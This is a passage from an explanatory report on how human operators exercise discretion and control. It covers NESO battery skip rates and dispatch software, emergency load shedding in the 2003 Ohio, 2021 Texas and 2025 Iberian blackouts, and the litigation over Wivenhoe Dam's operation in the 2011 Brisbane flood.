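The breakdown by technology partly supports a 2024 open letter from leading battery developers, which said dispatchers were ignoring batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants built to run at peak times. LCP Delta calculated that skips cost batteries £6.5 million in revenue from offers over the nine months, while smaller gas plants gained. But the largest gain, £15.6 million from bids and offers together, went to pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill. Large, efficient gas plants lost £11.2 million.

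### Skips that nobody chose

NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* presents the results of a project that tested 25 possible causes of skips and concluded in April 2026. The discretion of individual dispatchers had a weak effect. Strong effects came from the duties of units that help control the frequency or provide reserves, and from the way NESO divides units into zones. These results suggest that the skip rate does not measure how often dispatchers override price order.

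NESO created the zones to share out work in the control room. Each unit belongs to one zone, such as North, Wind or Battery. Software calculates a power target for each zone, and dispatchers then choose units within the zone to meet it. Suppose the targets are 50 MW for the battery zone and 100 MW for another zone, and 80 MW of batteries are cheaper than anything in the other zone. Even if every dispatcher takes the cheapest units in their own zone, 30 MW of those batteries will stand idle. NESO then records a skip, although nobody decided to reject those batteries.

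Dispatchers once had more influence over the targets. NESO's *Answers to your questions* explains that, before a software change planned for October 2024, the control room estimated the battery zone's target by hand, without software advice. If the estimate was too low, batteries would have been skipped however well dispatchers chose among them.

The software can also cause skips when it minimizes total cost across several periods. Some units take time to change their output, so the software may buy a little energy at a poor price in one period to get a lot at a good price in the next. A method that assesses each period separately records this as a skip.

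The finding about discretion also has limits. The analysts, who kept the dispatchers anonymous, found a moderate relationship between skips and having worked fewer of the shifts in the data. NESO says this result has "clear limitations" and plans a more precise analysis. The evidence so far suggests that replacing one dispatcher with another would change the skip rate much less than changing the zones or the counting rules would.

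### From choosing units to setting limits

The Open Balancing Platform, which NESO's predecessor introduced in December 2023, let dispatchers do more in the time they had. According to the launch notice (National Grid ESO, 2023), they could choose from a pre-selected list of units and send hundreds of instructions with one button. In an example from NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025), a task that took 600 clicks in the old software took seven in the new.

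Dispatchers always had the authority to use fifty small batteries instead of one large gas plant, but with the old software they often lacked the time. Automation gave them more effective control in that respect, but it also made each instruction harder to examine. NESO's control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, an average of nearly five a minute. A dispatcher who sends several hundred instructions at once can check the total and look for oddities, but cannot consider each battery individually.

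A further planned change, called "optimisation within a constraint", would have dispatchers set limits instead of choosing units. They would define how much power may cross a congested part of the network, and the software would choose the units by comparing prices and technical limits over time. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* gives April 2026 as the start date. NESO expects the change to reduce manual work and skips.

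Suppose the lines out of a region can safely carry 1,000 MW, but a cautious dispatcher enters a limit of 900 MW. The software picks the cheapest way to cut the region's output by 100 MW, and NESO pays the plants to do it. At £70 per MWh, this wastes £7,000 an hour, yet the skip rate is zero. If the dispatcher enters 1,100 MW instead, the lines may overload, and the skip rate can still be zero.

NESO's method for counting skips behind congested lines assumes that the dispatcher chose the correct limit, because working out the correct one is complex and the answer keeps changing. As software takes over the choice of units, the skip rate may fall while the dispatchers' most important mistakes, those in choosing limits, go uncounted. An auditor would have to check the limits separately by comparing them with what the lines could have carried.

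### When every override counts as a cost

A skip rate counts all departures from price order, including those that saved money. NESO's clearest example is a battery behind congested lines. On a windy day in Scotland, the lines to the south may be full when a battery is due to discharge. Paying the owner not to discharge it is often the cheapest way to reduce the flow. But the battery still holds its energy, so the owner schedules it to discharge in the next half-hour, and NESO has to pay again.

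Suppose the lines stay full for five half-hours, and NESO could either pay the battery £20 per MWh to hold back 10 MWh or pay a wind farm £60 per MWh to produce 10 MWh less.

| Choice | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the battery back every time | 5 × £200 | £1,000 |
| Let the battery discharge once and turn down the wind farm | 1 × £600 | £600 |

The second choice is £400 cheaper if the battery does not recharge and discharge again. But the battery is cheaper in the first half-hour, so a dispatcher who makes the second choice creates a skip.

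Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that paying batteries repeatedly in this way added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. NESO's estimate for skips comes to about £35 million over the year. The two estimates cover different kinds of action, so comparing them cannot establish whether skipping is cheaper in general. They do show that following price order can be expensive, which the skip rate does not measure. NESO says its dispatchers sometimes decline a battery to avoid this expense, and that it records those decisions as skips.

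A count of this kind can discourage useful overrides. Let *B* be the saving a dispatcher expects from an override, and *k* the saving that would make a mark on the record seem worth it. A dispatcher who cares only about cost overrides when *B* > 0. One who worries about the record overrides only when

*B* > *k*

If *k* is £1,000, the dispatcher in the earlier example uses the battery now and loses the £600 saving, so the skip rate improves but the cost goes up. Pressure to keep overrides down also weakens freedom from penalty, one of the five conditions for effective control, and makes dispatchers more likely to accept bad recommendations they would otherwise have refused.

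It is not clear whether this has happened in NESO's control room. In January 2026 NESO proposed a temporary skip-rate target of about 30 per cent for the control room as a whole, not for individuals. It acknowledged that a lower skip rate does not guarantee a lower cost. Dyke wrote that the work was "never about chasing a metric". But one of NESO's new tools shows dispatchers which units they should instruct in order to minimise skips, and a dispatcher who follows it may come to treat the lowest skip rate as the right answer.

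Battery owners have good reasons to want skip rates published. They invest expecting dispatchers to use the cheapest suitable unit, and without published figures they could not show that they were being passed over. Someone at NESO's January 2026 forum also questioned holding batteries back for later and asked whether NESO should instead buy more reserves, which would pay owners for waiting. NESO concedes that skip rates have been too high and its decisions too hard to follow from outside.

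Control room staff argue that the measure assumes perfect hindsight. Dispatchers have to act before they know how demand, wind and equipment will behave. A precaution that proves unnecessary looks like wasted money afterwards, while the figures do not show the blackouts that precautions prevented. PJM (2025) makes a similar argument about the extra payments that result when its operators act to keep the grid reliable. These payments can be a sign that market prices do not fully reward what the grid needs, so the cost may reflect a fault in the market's design rather than in the operator's decision.

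The count of skips has been useful because it drew attention to clumsy software and badly divided zones, which NESO could fix without asking dispatchers to override less. But it is a poor basis for judging a particular decision, and a target for it makes sense only alongside a measure of total cost. NESO plans to equip its future control room with systems that log key decisions and the reasons for them. With such a log, a reviewer could judge a skip by what the dispatcher knew at the time. The reviewer should also examine some decisions that followed price order, because a dispatcher who pays the same battery five times in an afternoon never appears on a list of skips.

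NESO is also considering changing the rule itself. It consulted until 26 November 2026 on options that include turning down generators before batteries when lines out of a region are full. Under that option, dispatchers who now decline a battery for that reason would be following the rule, much as water managers at Lake Mendocino did after the Corps wrote their exception into the manual.

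## Operators' authority to cut power in an emergency

When a grid is close to collapse, a dispatcher's most drastic option is load shedding, cutting off some customers to save supply for the rest. North American operators have long had the authority to do this. Emergencies in Ohio, Texas and Spain show that this authority can be of little use when operators lack information, time or a working way to act.

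### Automatic and manual load shedding

Relays carry out the fastest load shedding. A relay measures conditions at one point on the grid and opens a switch when the reading passes a set value. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), under-frequency relays in North America generally start disconnecting customers when frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, and disconnect more in steps if it keeps falling. Regional schemes had to be able to disconnect at least 25 to 30 per cent of demand. The last step comes just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which power plants disconnect to avoid damage.

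Some companies also install relays that respond to low voltage. Voltage can collapse around one city while frequency, which is shared by the whole grid, hardly changes. These relays typically act after a delay of several seconds, and in 2003 installing them was optional.

Operators order load shedding by hand when frequency or voltage is falling more slowly. They can choose the amount, spare hospitals and police stations, and rotate the cuts so that no district goes without power for too long. But they can prevent a collapse only if

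time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time left

A water manager with a storm on the way faces the same comparison, but usually has days.

### What the reliability standards require

In 2003, NERC's policies gave operators both the authority and the responsibility to act in an emergency, up to cutting off customers with a firm right to supply. The Task Force urged the two governments to make reliability rules mandatory, and Congress provided for that in the United States in 2005. In the versions in force in the mid-2020s, several NERC standards cover the operator's position:

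- Authority: TOP-001 requires a company that runs a transmission network to keep it reliable, through its own actions or by instructing others. Those others must comply unless they physically cannot, or unless complying would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements.
- Certification: PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time control posts with people who hold a NERC certificate.
- Training: PER-005 requires a training programme based on the tasks operators perform. Companies responsible for limits whose breach could spread a failure must also use simulation in emergency training.
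- Load-shedding plans: EOP-011 requires plans for manual load shedding that overlap as little as possible with the automatic kind.

These duties fall on companies, so an operator's authority in practice depends on the employer passing it on. Certification is also limited evidence that someone can handle a crisis. The operators in Ohio in 2003 were all certified, but their certification covered basic operations and included little on emergencies.

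### Ohio, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, whose operators did not know that their alarms had stopped working.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.14 | The alarm software fails |
| 2.32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, calls about a line that briefly switched off |
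| 2.54 | The backup computer fails |
| 3.05 | A first main line touches a tree and switches off |
| 3.32 | A second main line does the same |
| 3.41 | A third main line does the same |
| 3.42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 3.45 | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 4.05 | A fourth line, Sammis-Star, switches off and the cascade begins |
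| 4.12 | Most of the affected area has lost power |

FirstEnergy's system did not warn operators when its alarms failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When AEP called again at 3.19 about the earlier fault, the operator replied that there had been no alarm and therefore no problem. FirstEnergy's computer staff had received automatic messages about the failed servers. They restarted one at 3.08 and believed they had fixed it, but did not check with the control room. A tree-trimming crew saw the second line hit a tree but reported the wrong line.

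FirstEnergy's system was still receiving correct data and passing them on to its neighbours. An operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the screens for changes, although a screen at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The control room also had no wall map of the network, which might have shown at a glance which lines were out.

The Task Force used computer models to test whether shedding 500 or 1,000 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 3.41 could have stopped the blackout. Such a cut might not have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree, but would have prevented the loss of Sammis-Star. As other lines failed, the necessary cut grew to 1,500 MW. The investigators concluded that operators or relays could have averted the blackout by cutting that much before Sammis-Star switched off, at 4.05 and 57 seconds, but not afterwards.

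This finding describes what a cut would have achieved, but not whether the operators could have made one in time. They had about 24 minutes after the first of them recognised the computer problem. But FirstEnergy had few switches for disconnecting customers remotely, and its plans assumed a shortage of power, in which staff could travel to substations and rotate the cuts. Cutting 1,500 MW in 24 minutes might have been impossible. With working alarms, the operators would have had an hour from the loss of the first line, and a smaller cut would have been enough at the start.

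The first failure was therefore a lack of information, which used up most of the time the operators had. They also lacked knowledge, because they had no simulator training and had never experienced a major disturbance. When plants and neighbours called, the operators rarely told one another what they had heard, and one decided that the trouble must be "somebody else's problem".

FirstEnergy's operators clearly had authority to shed load. The authority of the Midwest ISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, is less clear. The Task Force lists its dispatchers among those with authority to act, but also finds that the organisation lacked clear responsibility and authority for what was needed that day.

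### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, the operators could see the emergency. Shortly after midnight on 15 February 2021, extreme cold was forcing power plants to shut down faster than ERCOT could replace their output. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the standards body (NERC), describes what ERCOT's operators ordered.

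| Time (a.m.) | Total cut ordered so far (MW) | Frequency (hertz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1.45 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1.50 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1.55 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 2.00 | 10,500 | Recovering, and above 60 by 2.02 |

The first cut brought frequency back to normal within six minutes. But as more plants failed between 1.35 and 1.49, ERCOT lost over 3,200 MW of generation, and its operators ordered only 1,000 MW of further cuts. A larger order at 1.40 might have kept the grid out of danger, but it would have cut off more homes on a freezing night, and the decline in frequency might have stopped by itself.

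At 1:51 frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on the protective relays at many power plants. If it had stayed below that level for the full nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running. That could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54 and rose back above 59.4 at 1:55, after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below that level. The timer had 4 minutes and 37 seconds left.

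The margin was thinner than that suggests, because ERCOT's operators had to instruct transmission companies to cut off customers, and the companies then had to open the switches. By 1.54 the operators had ordered 5,000 MW of cuts, but demand had fallen by only about 2,700 MW since the first order. By 2.15 it had fallen by the full amount. If the operators had waited until the timer had nearly run out, even a very large order would probably have come too late.

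They met all five conditions well enough to prevent a total collapse. Their means of cutting power proved much weaker over the following days, when ERCOT needed cuts of up to 20,000 MW. Transmission companies were supposed to rotate the cuts, but they also had to keep at least 25 per cent of demand connected to the automatic relays as a last defence. At the worst point, manual cuts accounted for another 28 per cent. Companies also had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, so they had few districts left to switch off in place of those already dark. Some customers went without power for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the storm, most of them from causes connected with the power cuts.

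ERCOT also did not fully know what its orders would do. Most of the gas production and processing sites the investigators surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers. Cutting their electricity reduced the supply of gas to power plants, which made the shortage worse, although FERC and NERC could not establish by how much. The operators therefore had effective control over whether the grid collapsed, but much less over who lost power and for how long.

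### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 involved excessively high voltage, which load shedding does not correct. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, calls it the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts found no single cause.

Voltage depends on reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that alternating current needs but that does no useful work. Too much raises voltage, and too little lowers it. Lightly loaded lines add reactive power to the network. Power plants can be set to absorb it, and a grid company can also connect large coils, called shunt reactors, that do the same. A presentation published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, lists switching lines, reactors and capacitors and adjusting transformers as manual actions. The automatic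 responses come mainly from power plants and electronic equipment.

That morning, operators in Spain first faced oscillations, which are repeated swings in power and voltage across the grid. They followed a protocol agreed with the French grid company, and the swings died down. According to ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), these measures also reduced the load on power lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range.

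The operators had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations because voltage was too low. Power Magazine reports that this happened only minutes before the voltage rose. The operators reconnected some, which helped to steady the voltage until 12.32, when about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. They could not connect the rest in time because each manual switching operation needed a decision and some processing.

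The cascade then took 24 seconds:

- At 12.32 and 57 seconds, a transformer disconnected near Granada, and 355 MW of generation went with it.
- At 12.33 and 16 seconds, 727 MW disconnected around Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 MW across several provinces.
- At 12.33 and 19 seconds, frequency was falling and the peninsula had lost step with the rest of Europe.
- At 12.33 and 21 seconds, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

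Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed this and switched in a reactor within 24 seconds. According to a passage from the final report, reprinted on the Spanish blog *Licencia Creative Commons* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its reference level for 16 seconds. Under European rules for classifying incidents, high voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds.

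Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers can raise voltage further, because it lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Cutting off Madrid would therefore have been the wrong response, even if an operator had full authority to do it.

Once the cascade had begun, operators had too little time to intervene. In the minutes before, the main weakness was in their means of controlling the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, argued that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the rapid voltage control that certain power plants were supposed to provide. The company has an interest in that account, but the expert panel's findings partly support it. Many renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional ones fell short of their requirements.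 However, the panel also lists the slow manual switching of reactors among the causes. Connecting the other 42 per cent earlier would have lowered the voltage, though perhaps not by enough to prevent the first disconnections.

### Authority and the other four conditions

| Condition | Ohio, 2003 | Texas, 2021 | Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Failed: no alarms, and little emergency training | Good on frequency, poor on gas supply | Voltage was visible, but many plants' disconnection settings did not match the rules or the grid's needs |
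| Time | An hour from the first line loss, mostly lost | 4 minutes 37 seconds to spare | Failed: 24 seconds |
| Authority | Present | Present | Present for the actions operators took |
| Means | Doubtful: few remote switches | Enough to prevent collapse, too little to rotate cuts | Failed: slow reactors, and load shedding was no remedy |
| Freedom from penalty | Not what stopped them | Did not prevent action | Not what stopped them |

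The evidence on authority in Spain is indirect. Operators there were already switching reactors and following the protocol with France, so they did not need special permission for those steps. Allowing for the indirect evidence from Spain, operators had formal authority in all three events, and what they could do with it depended on their information, time or means.

Authority still matters. If ERCOT's operators had needed a regulator's approval for each cut and had requested it when frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, a ten-minute wait would have outlasted the relays' timer. They were able to use their information and their few minutes because they could order cuts without approval. All three events come from grids where operators already had that power, so they cannot show how often a lack of it would cause a blackout.

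### Whether automatic protection does better

One objection is that grid companies should not rely on operators to respond this quickly. In Spain, only automatic equipment could have responded within seconds. The expert panel recommends better voltage control at power plants and defence plans that can handle rapid voltage changes. In Ohio, low-voltage relays could have cut 1,500 MW even if no one had noticed that the alarms had failed. The Task Force thought this might have prevented the blackout.

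The Texas emergency is a partial counterexample. Relays there were set to disconnect customers at 59.3 hertz, but the timers that disconnect power plants started at 59.4. If frequency had stayed at 59.35 for nine minutes, 17,000 MW of generation would have switched off while the relays left customers connected. Frequency spent more than four minutes in that gap before the operators' orders to cut power raised it. Only about 276 MW of customers' demand disconnected automatically. Engineers could close the gap by changing the settings, but FERC and NERC warn that a sudden automatic cut might have pushed frequency or local voltage too high and disconnected more plants.

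Automatic protection can also spread a failure. In 2003, relays on many important lines reacted to heavy loads as if they were short circuits, and switched the lines off so fast that the cascade reached far beyond Ohio. Under-frequency relays then disconnected about 25,000 MW of demand across the region, but large areas still lost electricity because power was swinging too violently for the grid to settle. Other relays limited the damage by separating Pennsylvania from New York. All of these relays operated according to their settings.

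The objection is therefore right about events that last seconds. When operators have minutes, as in Texas, they can correct for a situation that the settings do not cover, so a grid needs both preset responses and operators who can act. In Spain, the operators on duty could not intervene during the 24 seconds, so any effective control lay with the engineers, plant owners and regulators who had decided beforehand how the equipment would respond.

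## The Wivenhoe Dam litigation after the 2011 Brisbane flood

When floodwater filled Wivenhoe Dam in January 2011, the engineers in charge had working gates, the authority to set the releases and several days to act. Their manual told them how to choose among four strategies. Investigators, lawyers and judges spent the next eleven years disagreeing about what the manual had required of them.

### Two purposes and five objectives

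Seqwater, a public authority that supplies the region's water, owns Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River upstream of Brisbane. The dam stores drinking water up to a "full supply level" of 67 metres above sea level, about 45 per cent of its capacity, and the space above that holds back floods. Engineers cannot control Lockyer Creek or the Bremer River, which join the Brisbane River below the dam, so they try to keep the dam's largest releases from coinciding with floods from these tributaries.

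The manual ranked the engineers' objectives. Ford and Gardner (2021), in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, list them from most to least important:

1. Keep the dams structurally safe.
2. Give urban areas the best possible protection from flooding.
3. Minimise disruption to rural life in the valleys, which mainly meant keeping low bridges open.
4. Finish the flood with the reservoir at full supply level.
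5. Minimise harm to riverside plants and animals as the water goes down.

Engineers at Wivenhoe had to choose a strategy based on the reservoir level they predicted and the flows at two downstream gauges, Lowood and Moggill, rather than follow a rule curve.

| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Downstream flow (cubic metres per second) | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 67.25 to 68.5 m | Up to about 1,900, when the Mount Crosby bridge floods | Rural bridges |
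| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Predicted to stay below 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill | Changing from bridges to urban areas |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Predicted to exceed either figure; the aim is to stay below 4,000 at Moggill | Urban areas |
| W4 | Above 74 m | No limit | Safety of the dam |

The manual also banned engineers from opening the gates for flood control before the lake exceeded 67.25 metres. This protected the drinking water but limited how early they could make room for a storm.

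### The flood of January 2011

Four engineers shared the work during the flood.

| Time | Lake level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 67.10 m | The duty engineer closes the gates and declares the previous flood over |
| 6 January, 6 a.m. | 67.31 m | The lake is above the gate trigger, and the engineer declares a new flood event about two hours later |
| 7 January, 6 p.m. | 68.12 m | Releases have been under way for three hours |
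| 8 January, 8 a.m. | 68.52 m | The lake passes the upper limit for W1 |
| 9 January, 9 p.m. | 69.1 m | A model run that includes forecast rain predicts a peak of 75.11 m |
| 10 January, noon | 72.07 m | The dam is releasing 2,053 cubic metres per second |
| 11 January, 7 p.m. | 74.97 m | Releases reach 7,464 cubic metres per second |

Early on 10 January a manager at Brisbane City Council warned the engineers that damage in the city would begin at 3,500 cubic metres per second, not 4,000. The engineers stopped opening the gates further for about five hours. The next morning they moved to W4, knowing that the releases would flood parts of Brisbane. If the lake had reached 75.7 metres, a section of bank would have washed away, as designed, and released water that nobody could control.

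The flow at Moggill peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres per second on 12 January. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the trial judge in the Supreme Court of New South Wales attributed between 4,200 and 5,300 of that to the dam. Different releases could have reduced the flood but not prevented it. According to Ford and Gardner, experts simulated the best sequence of gate openings that engineers could have chosen at the time, and the flow still peaked at about 8,300. The appeal judges later noted that only owners whose property flooded because the flow exceeded 8,300 could have claimed for their losses.

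### The inquiry's doubts about the engineers' account

The state government set up a Commission of Inquiry within a week. In their March 2011 report, the engineers described an orderly response in which they had moved straight from W1 to W3 at 8 a.m. on 8 January, as the lake passed 68.5 metres. The inquiry relied on this account in its interim report. In January 2012 the newspaper *The Australian* pointed to documents that contradicted the engineers' account. The inquiry reopened its hearings for ten days and heard 27 witnesses, according to Water Power Magazine.

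According to Jerrard (2012), in *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material*, the inquiry found that no document written during the flood supported a move to strategy W3 on 8 January. On the afternoon of 9 January, the engineers' log placed the dam at "the top end of W1 and the bottom end of W2". Three documents from the following week gave three different sets of dates for the strategy changes. The inquiry concluded that the engineer who wrote most of the March report assumed the team had complied with the manual, then worked out when the strategies must have changed.

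The inquiry found that the engineers had breached the manual's requirement to choose a strategy consciously and know throughout each shift which one they were following. Claims Journal (2012) reports that the inquiry also found they had used the wrong release strategy before the flooding.

Nobody could tell from the gate records which strategy the engineers had followed. W1 allowed releases of up to about 1,900 cubic metres per second, and W3 had no minimum. Releases did not exceed 1,900 until 8 a.m. on 10 January, so until then they were consistent with both strategies, and the inquiry called them "intractably neutral".

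The inquiry recommended that the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission investigate three of the engineers over their documents and testimony.

### A contradiction in the manual

The misconduct commission asked John Jerrard, a retired appeal judge, to examine the material. He found that the manual gave two incompatible tests for W2. Under the flowchart, W2 applied when the lake was likely to exceed 68.5 metres and engineers expected flows below 3,500 cubic metres per second at Lowood and below 4,000 at Moggill. Four pages later, the definition of W2 also required them to keep the flow at each gauge no higher than its natural peak, meaning the peak without any water from the dam.

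On the morning of 8 January the natural peak at Lowood was about 530, and the dam was releasing more than 900. The total was far below 3,500, so the flowchart led to W2. But the manual's definition of W2 would have required the engineers to cut releases to between 80 and 153 while the lake was rising. The senior engineer calculated that they needed to release at least 680 to drain the floodwater within the manual's seven-day target. Jerrard called W2, as defined in the manual, "wishful thinking".

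Two outside engineers who reviewed the flood response also disagreed about W2. One thought it had been unworkable from the start, while the other followed the flowchart and could not see why the team had bypassed it. In October 2009, before the manual took effect, an engineer in the state's water department came close to spotting the problem. He pointed out that a low natural peak would become the maximum target flow and suggested adding a minimum. The department's director of dam safety replied that W2 and W3 had no minimum flows, and the definition stayed as it was.

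Jerrard concluded that the contradiction could explain the engineers' changing accounts without dishonesty, and advised against further action. The Crime and Misconduct Commission agreed. It had considered only what the engineers wrote and said afterwards, not whether how they operated the gates could be an offence.

Jerrard's explanation fits the change from W2 in the early documents to W3 in the March report. It doesn't show that anyone deliberately chose a strategy on 8 January, and Jerrard thought the engineers had concentrated on the objectives with little or no regard to strategies. The decision therefore cleared them of misconduct but did not settle whether they had run the dam competently.

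### The 2019 judgment

Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop in a Brisbane suburb, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. The case went to a court in New South Wales, apparently because Queensland did not yet have a class action law. The defendants were Seqwater, which employed two of the four engineers; SunWater, a state-owned company that employed the senior engineer; and the State of Queensland, which employed the fourth.

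The trial judge, Robert Beech-Jones, held that the manual required engineers to use rainfall forecasts when predicting the lake level and choosing a strategy. The engineers had instead based their releases on rain that had already fallen, and had planned only 12 to 15 hours ahead. They also kept releases low enough to spare the remaining bridges, which put the third objective ahead of the second. They never flooded a bridge during the flood by deciding to increase releases.

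The defendants argued that rainfall forecasts were too uncertain to use in this way. Water Source's *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe dam* reports that government and consultant scientists agreed. The forecasts were sometimes poor. On the morning of 9 January, forecasters predicted 40 to 60 millimetres over the catchment in the next 24 hours, and more than 140 fell. But a more accurate forecast would have given the engineers a stronger reason to release water early.

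Beech-Jones considered that the manual had largely settled this argument, because it acknowledged the uncertainty and still required engineers to use forecasts. A competent engineer could not set the manual aside over a disagreement with it, but had some latitude within it. The plaintiffs' expert had chosen strategies based on eight-day forecasts, but the judge held that a competent engineer could reject those forecasts as unreliable and use four-day ones. He accepted three of the expert's ten simulations of how the engineers should have run the dam.

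The Supreme Court of New South Wales found all four engineers negligent and held their employers liable. It attributed the problem to a "failure of approach" rather than mistakes in the heat of the moment. The court assigned 50 per cent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 per cent to SunWater and 20 per cent to the state.

SunWater and the state settled, while Seqwater alone appealed. A judge approved the settlement in May 2021. Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal* reports that it was worth A$440 million, about half of the total compensation.

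### Whether a predicted level includes releases

One of the two main points in the appeal was whether a "predicted" lake level meant the level the lake would reach if the engineers released no more water, or the level they expected given the releases they were making.

Suppose the lake stands at 68.0 metres. Forecast rain would raise it by 1.2 metres, and over the same period the current releases would lower it by 0.9 metres.

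| Reading | Predicted level | Strategy | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further releases | 68.0 + 1.2 = 69.2 m | W2 or W3 | Urban areas, or the change towards them |
| Releases continue | 68.0 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 68.3 m | W1 | Rural bridges |

The lake and the forecast are the same in both rows. Under the first reading, an engineer should prepare to accept bridge closures to keep space for a larger flood, while under the second, the engineer should try to keep the bridges open.

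The question affected real decisions. On the afternoon of 6 January, the duty engineer's model predicted a peak of 68.51 metres if the dam released nothing. That was one centimetre above the limit for W1, so under the second reading even a small release would have changed the strategy.

Beech-Jones adopted the first reading. The manual specified the "maximum" level, which the lake reaches only if nobody releases water. It also required engineers to leave out the dam's releases when predicting the flows at Lowood and Moggill.

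The three appeal judges adopted the second. Engineers had to repeat the prediction throughout the flood, and the judges saw no reason to count uncertain rain while ignoring releases the engineers controlled. According to a summary by Maurice Blackburn, the plaintiffs' law firm, the judges also reasoned that assuming no releases pushes engineers towards higher strategies even when the city is in no danger.

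The second reading is circular, because the strategy guides the releases and the releases help determine the strategy. The appeal judges accepted this as normal in a procedure that engineers keep repeating. This reading describes the lake more realistically, but it relies on the releases going ahead. If Lockyer Creek floods and the engineers have to cut releases, the remaining releases might take only 0.3 metres off the lake's level, which would then reach 68.9 metres in the example. The engineers would find that they should already have been in a higher strategy and had lost time in which they could have released more water.

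Following the first reading avoids that danger, but it means flooding bridges for storms that ordinary releases could have handled. The appeal judges had to decide what the manual meant, not which reading would make the safer rule.

### Ordinary care and the standard for public authorities

Seqwater's main argument was that the trial judge had held it to too strict a standard. The ordinary test, in section 9 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken precautions against the harm. Under section 36, a public authority is liable only for conduct "so unreasonable that no public or other authority" with its functions could properly consider it reasonable.

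The legal journal Hearsay quotes the appeal judges' scale of conduct, which shows the difference:

| Conduct | Liable under ordinary care | Liable as a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| The correct course, although someone might foreseeably suffer harm | No | No |
| An error of judgement, but not an unreasonable one | No | No |
| Something a reasonable person taking precautions would not have done | Yes | No |
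| Something nobody in that position could consider reasonable | Yes | Yes |

Beech-Jones had not applied section 36 because, in his view, the engineers were the negligent parties. They were not public authorities, and their employers were only vicariously liable. The appeal judges disagreed. They thought it would be surprising to judge the authority by a different standard from the people acting for it, since Seqwater could control floods only through trained professionals.

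The choice of test affected several decisions. Beech-Jones considered it unreasonable to stop opening the gates after the council's telephone call. The appeal judges thought an authority could properly take such a warning seriously, since it concerned millions of dollars of damage and the manual's 4,000 figure was imprecise.

The appeal judges also took a different view of 2 January, when the duty engineer stopped draining the lake while it was still 10 centimetres above full supply level. The forecast was for only 2 to 10 millimetres of rain over four days, and closing the gates let volunteers rescue lungfish from the pool below the dam. The manual allowed engineers to stop early for environmental reasons if the outlook was good. The lake then stayed below 67.25 metres until after 5 January. The judges saw no point in declaring a new flood event during those days, because the engineers would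 have had to staff a control room but could not have opened the gates.

Under the new reading of "predicted", much of the case about the later days failed. The appeal judges accepted that conditions late on 7 January supported W2 or W3, but not that every competent engineer had to choose one of them. In September 2021 they dismissed the claim against Seqwater.

The appeal judges had asked whether the engineers' choices fell outside the range of reasonable options, so their ruling does not show that those choices were the best available. They also rejected Seqwater's ground of appeal about weather forecasts. In April 2022 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear the case because it was not "a suitable vehicle" for considering section 36. In refusing, the court did not endorse the appeal judges' interpretation of that section.

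Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, written by the Queensland government's lawyers, concludes that the decision gives public authorities more scope to defend negligence claims. An authority can give its staff more room for judgement if an honest mistake is unlikely to lead to a large damages bill. But people whose losses result from conduct in the third row of the table must bear them, even when a private company would have had to pay.

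### What following the manual protected

Queensland also had a law specifically for dams with approved manuals. Under section 374 of the Water Supply (Safety and Reliability) Act 2008, a dam owner was not liable for anything done "honestly and without negligence in observing the procedures". In such cases, the state took on any liability the owner would otherwise have had.

This protection was limited. An owner had to show that it had followed the procedures, which was difficult when a flowchart and a definition conflicted. It lost the protection if it had been negligent, so the section was mainly useful against claims that did not depend on negligence. The section also did not protect an owner whose engineers departed from the manual, even for a good reason.

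Another section of the Civil Liability Act protects professionals who act in a way that many respected peers accept as competent. The defendants tried to rely on practice at other dams, but the judge found that engineers there followed their manuals, so their practice could not excuse engineers who had not. Section 36 gave Seqwater more protection than either of these protections, because it covered reasonable disagreement about what the manual required.

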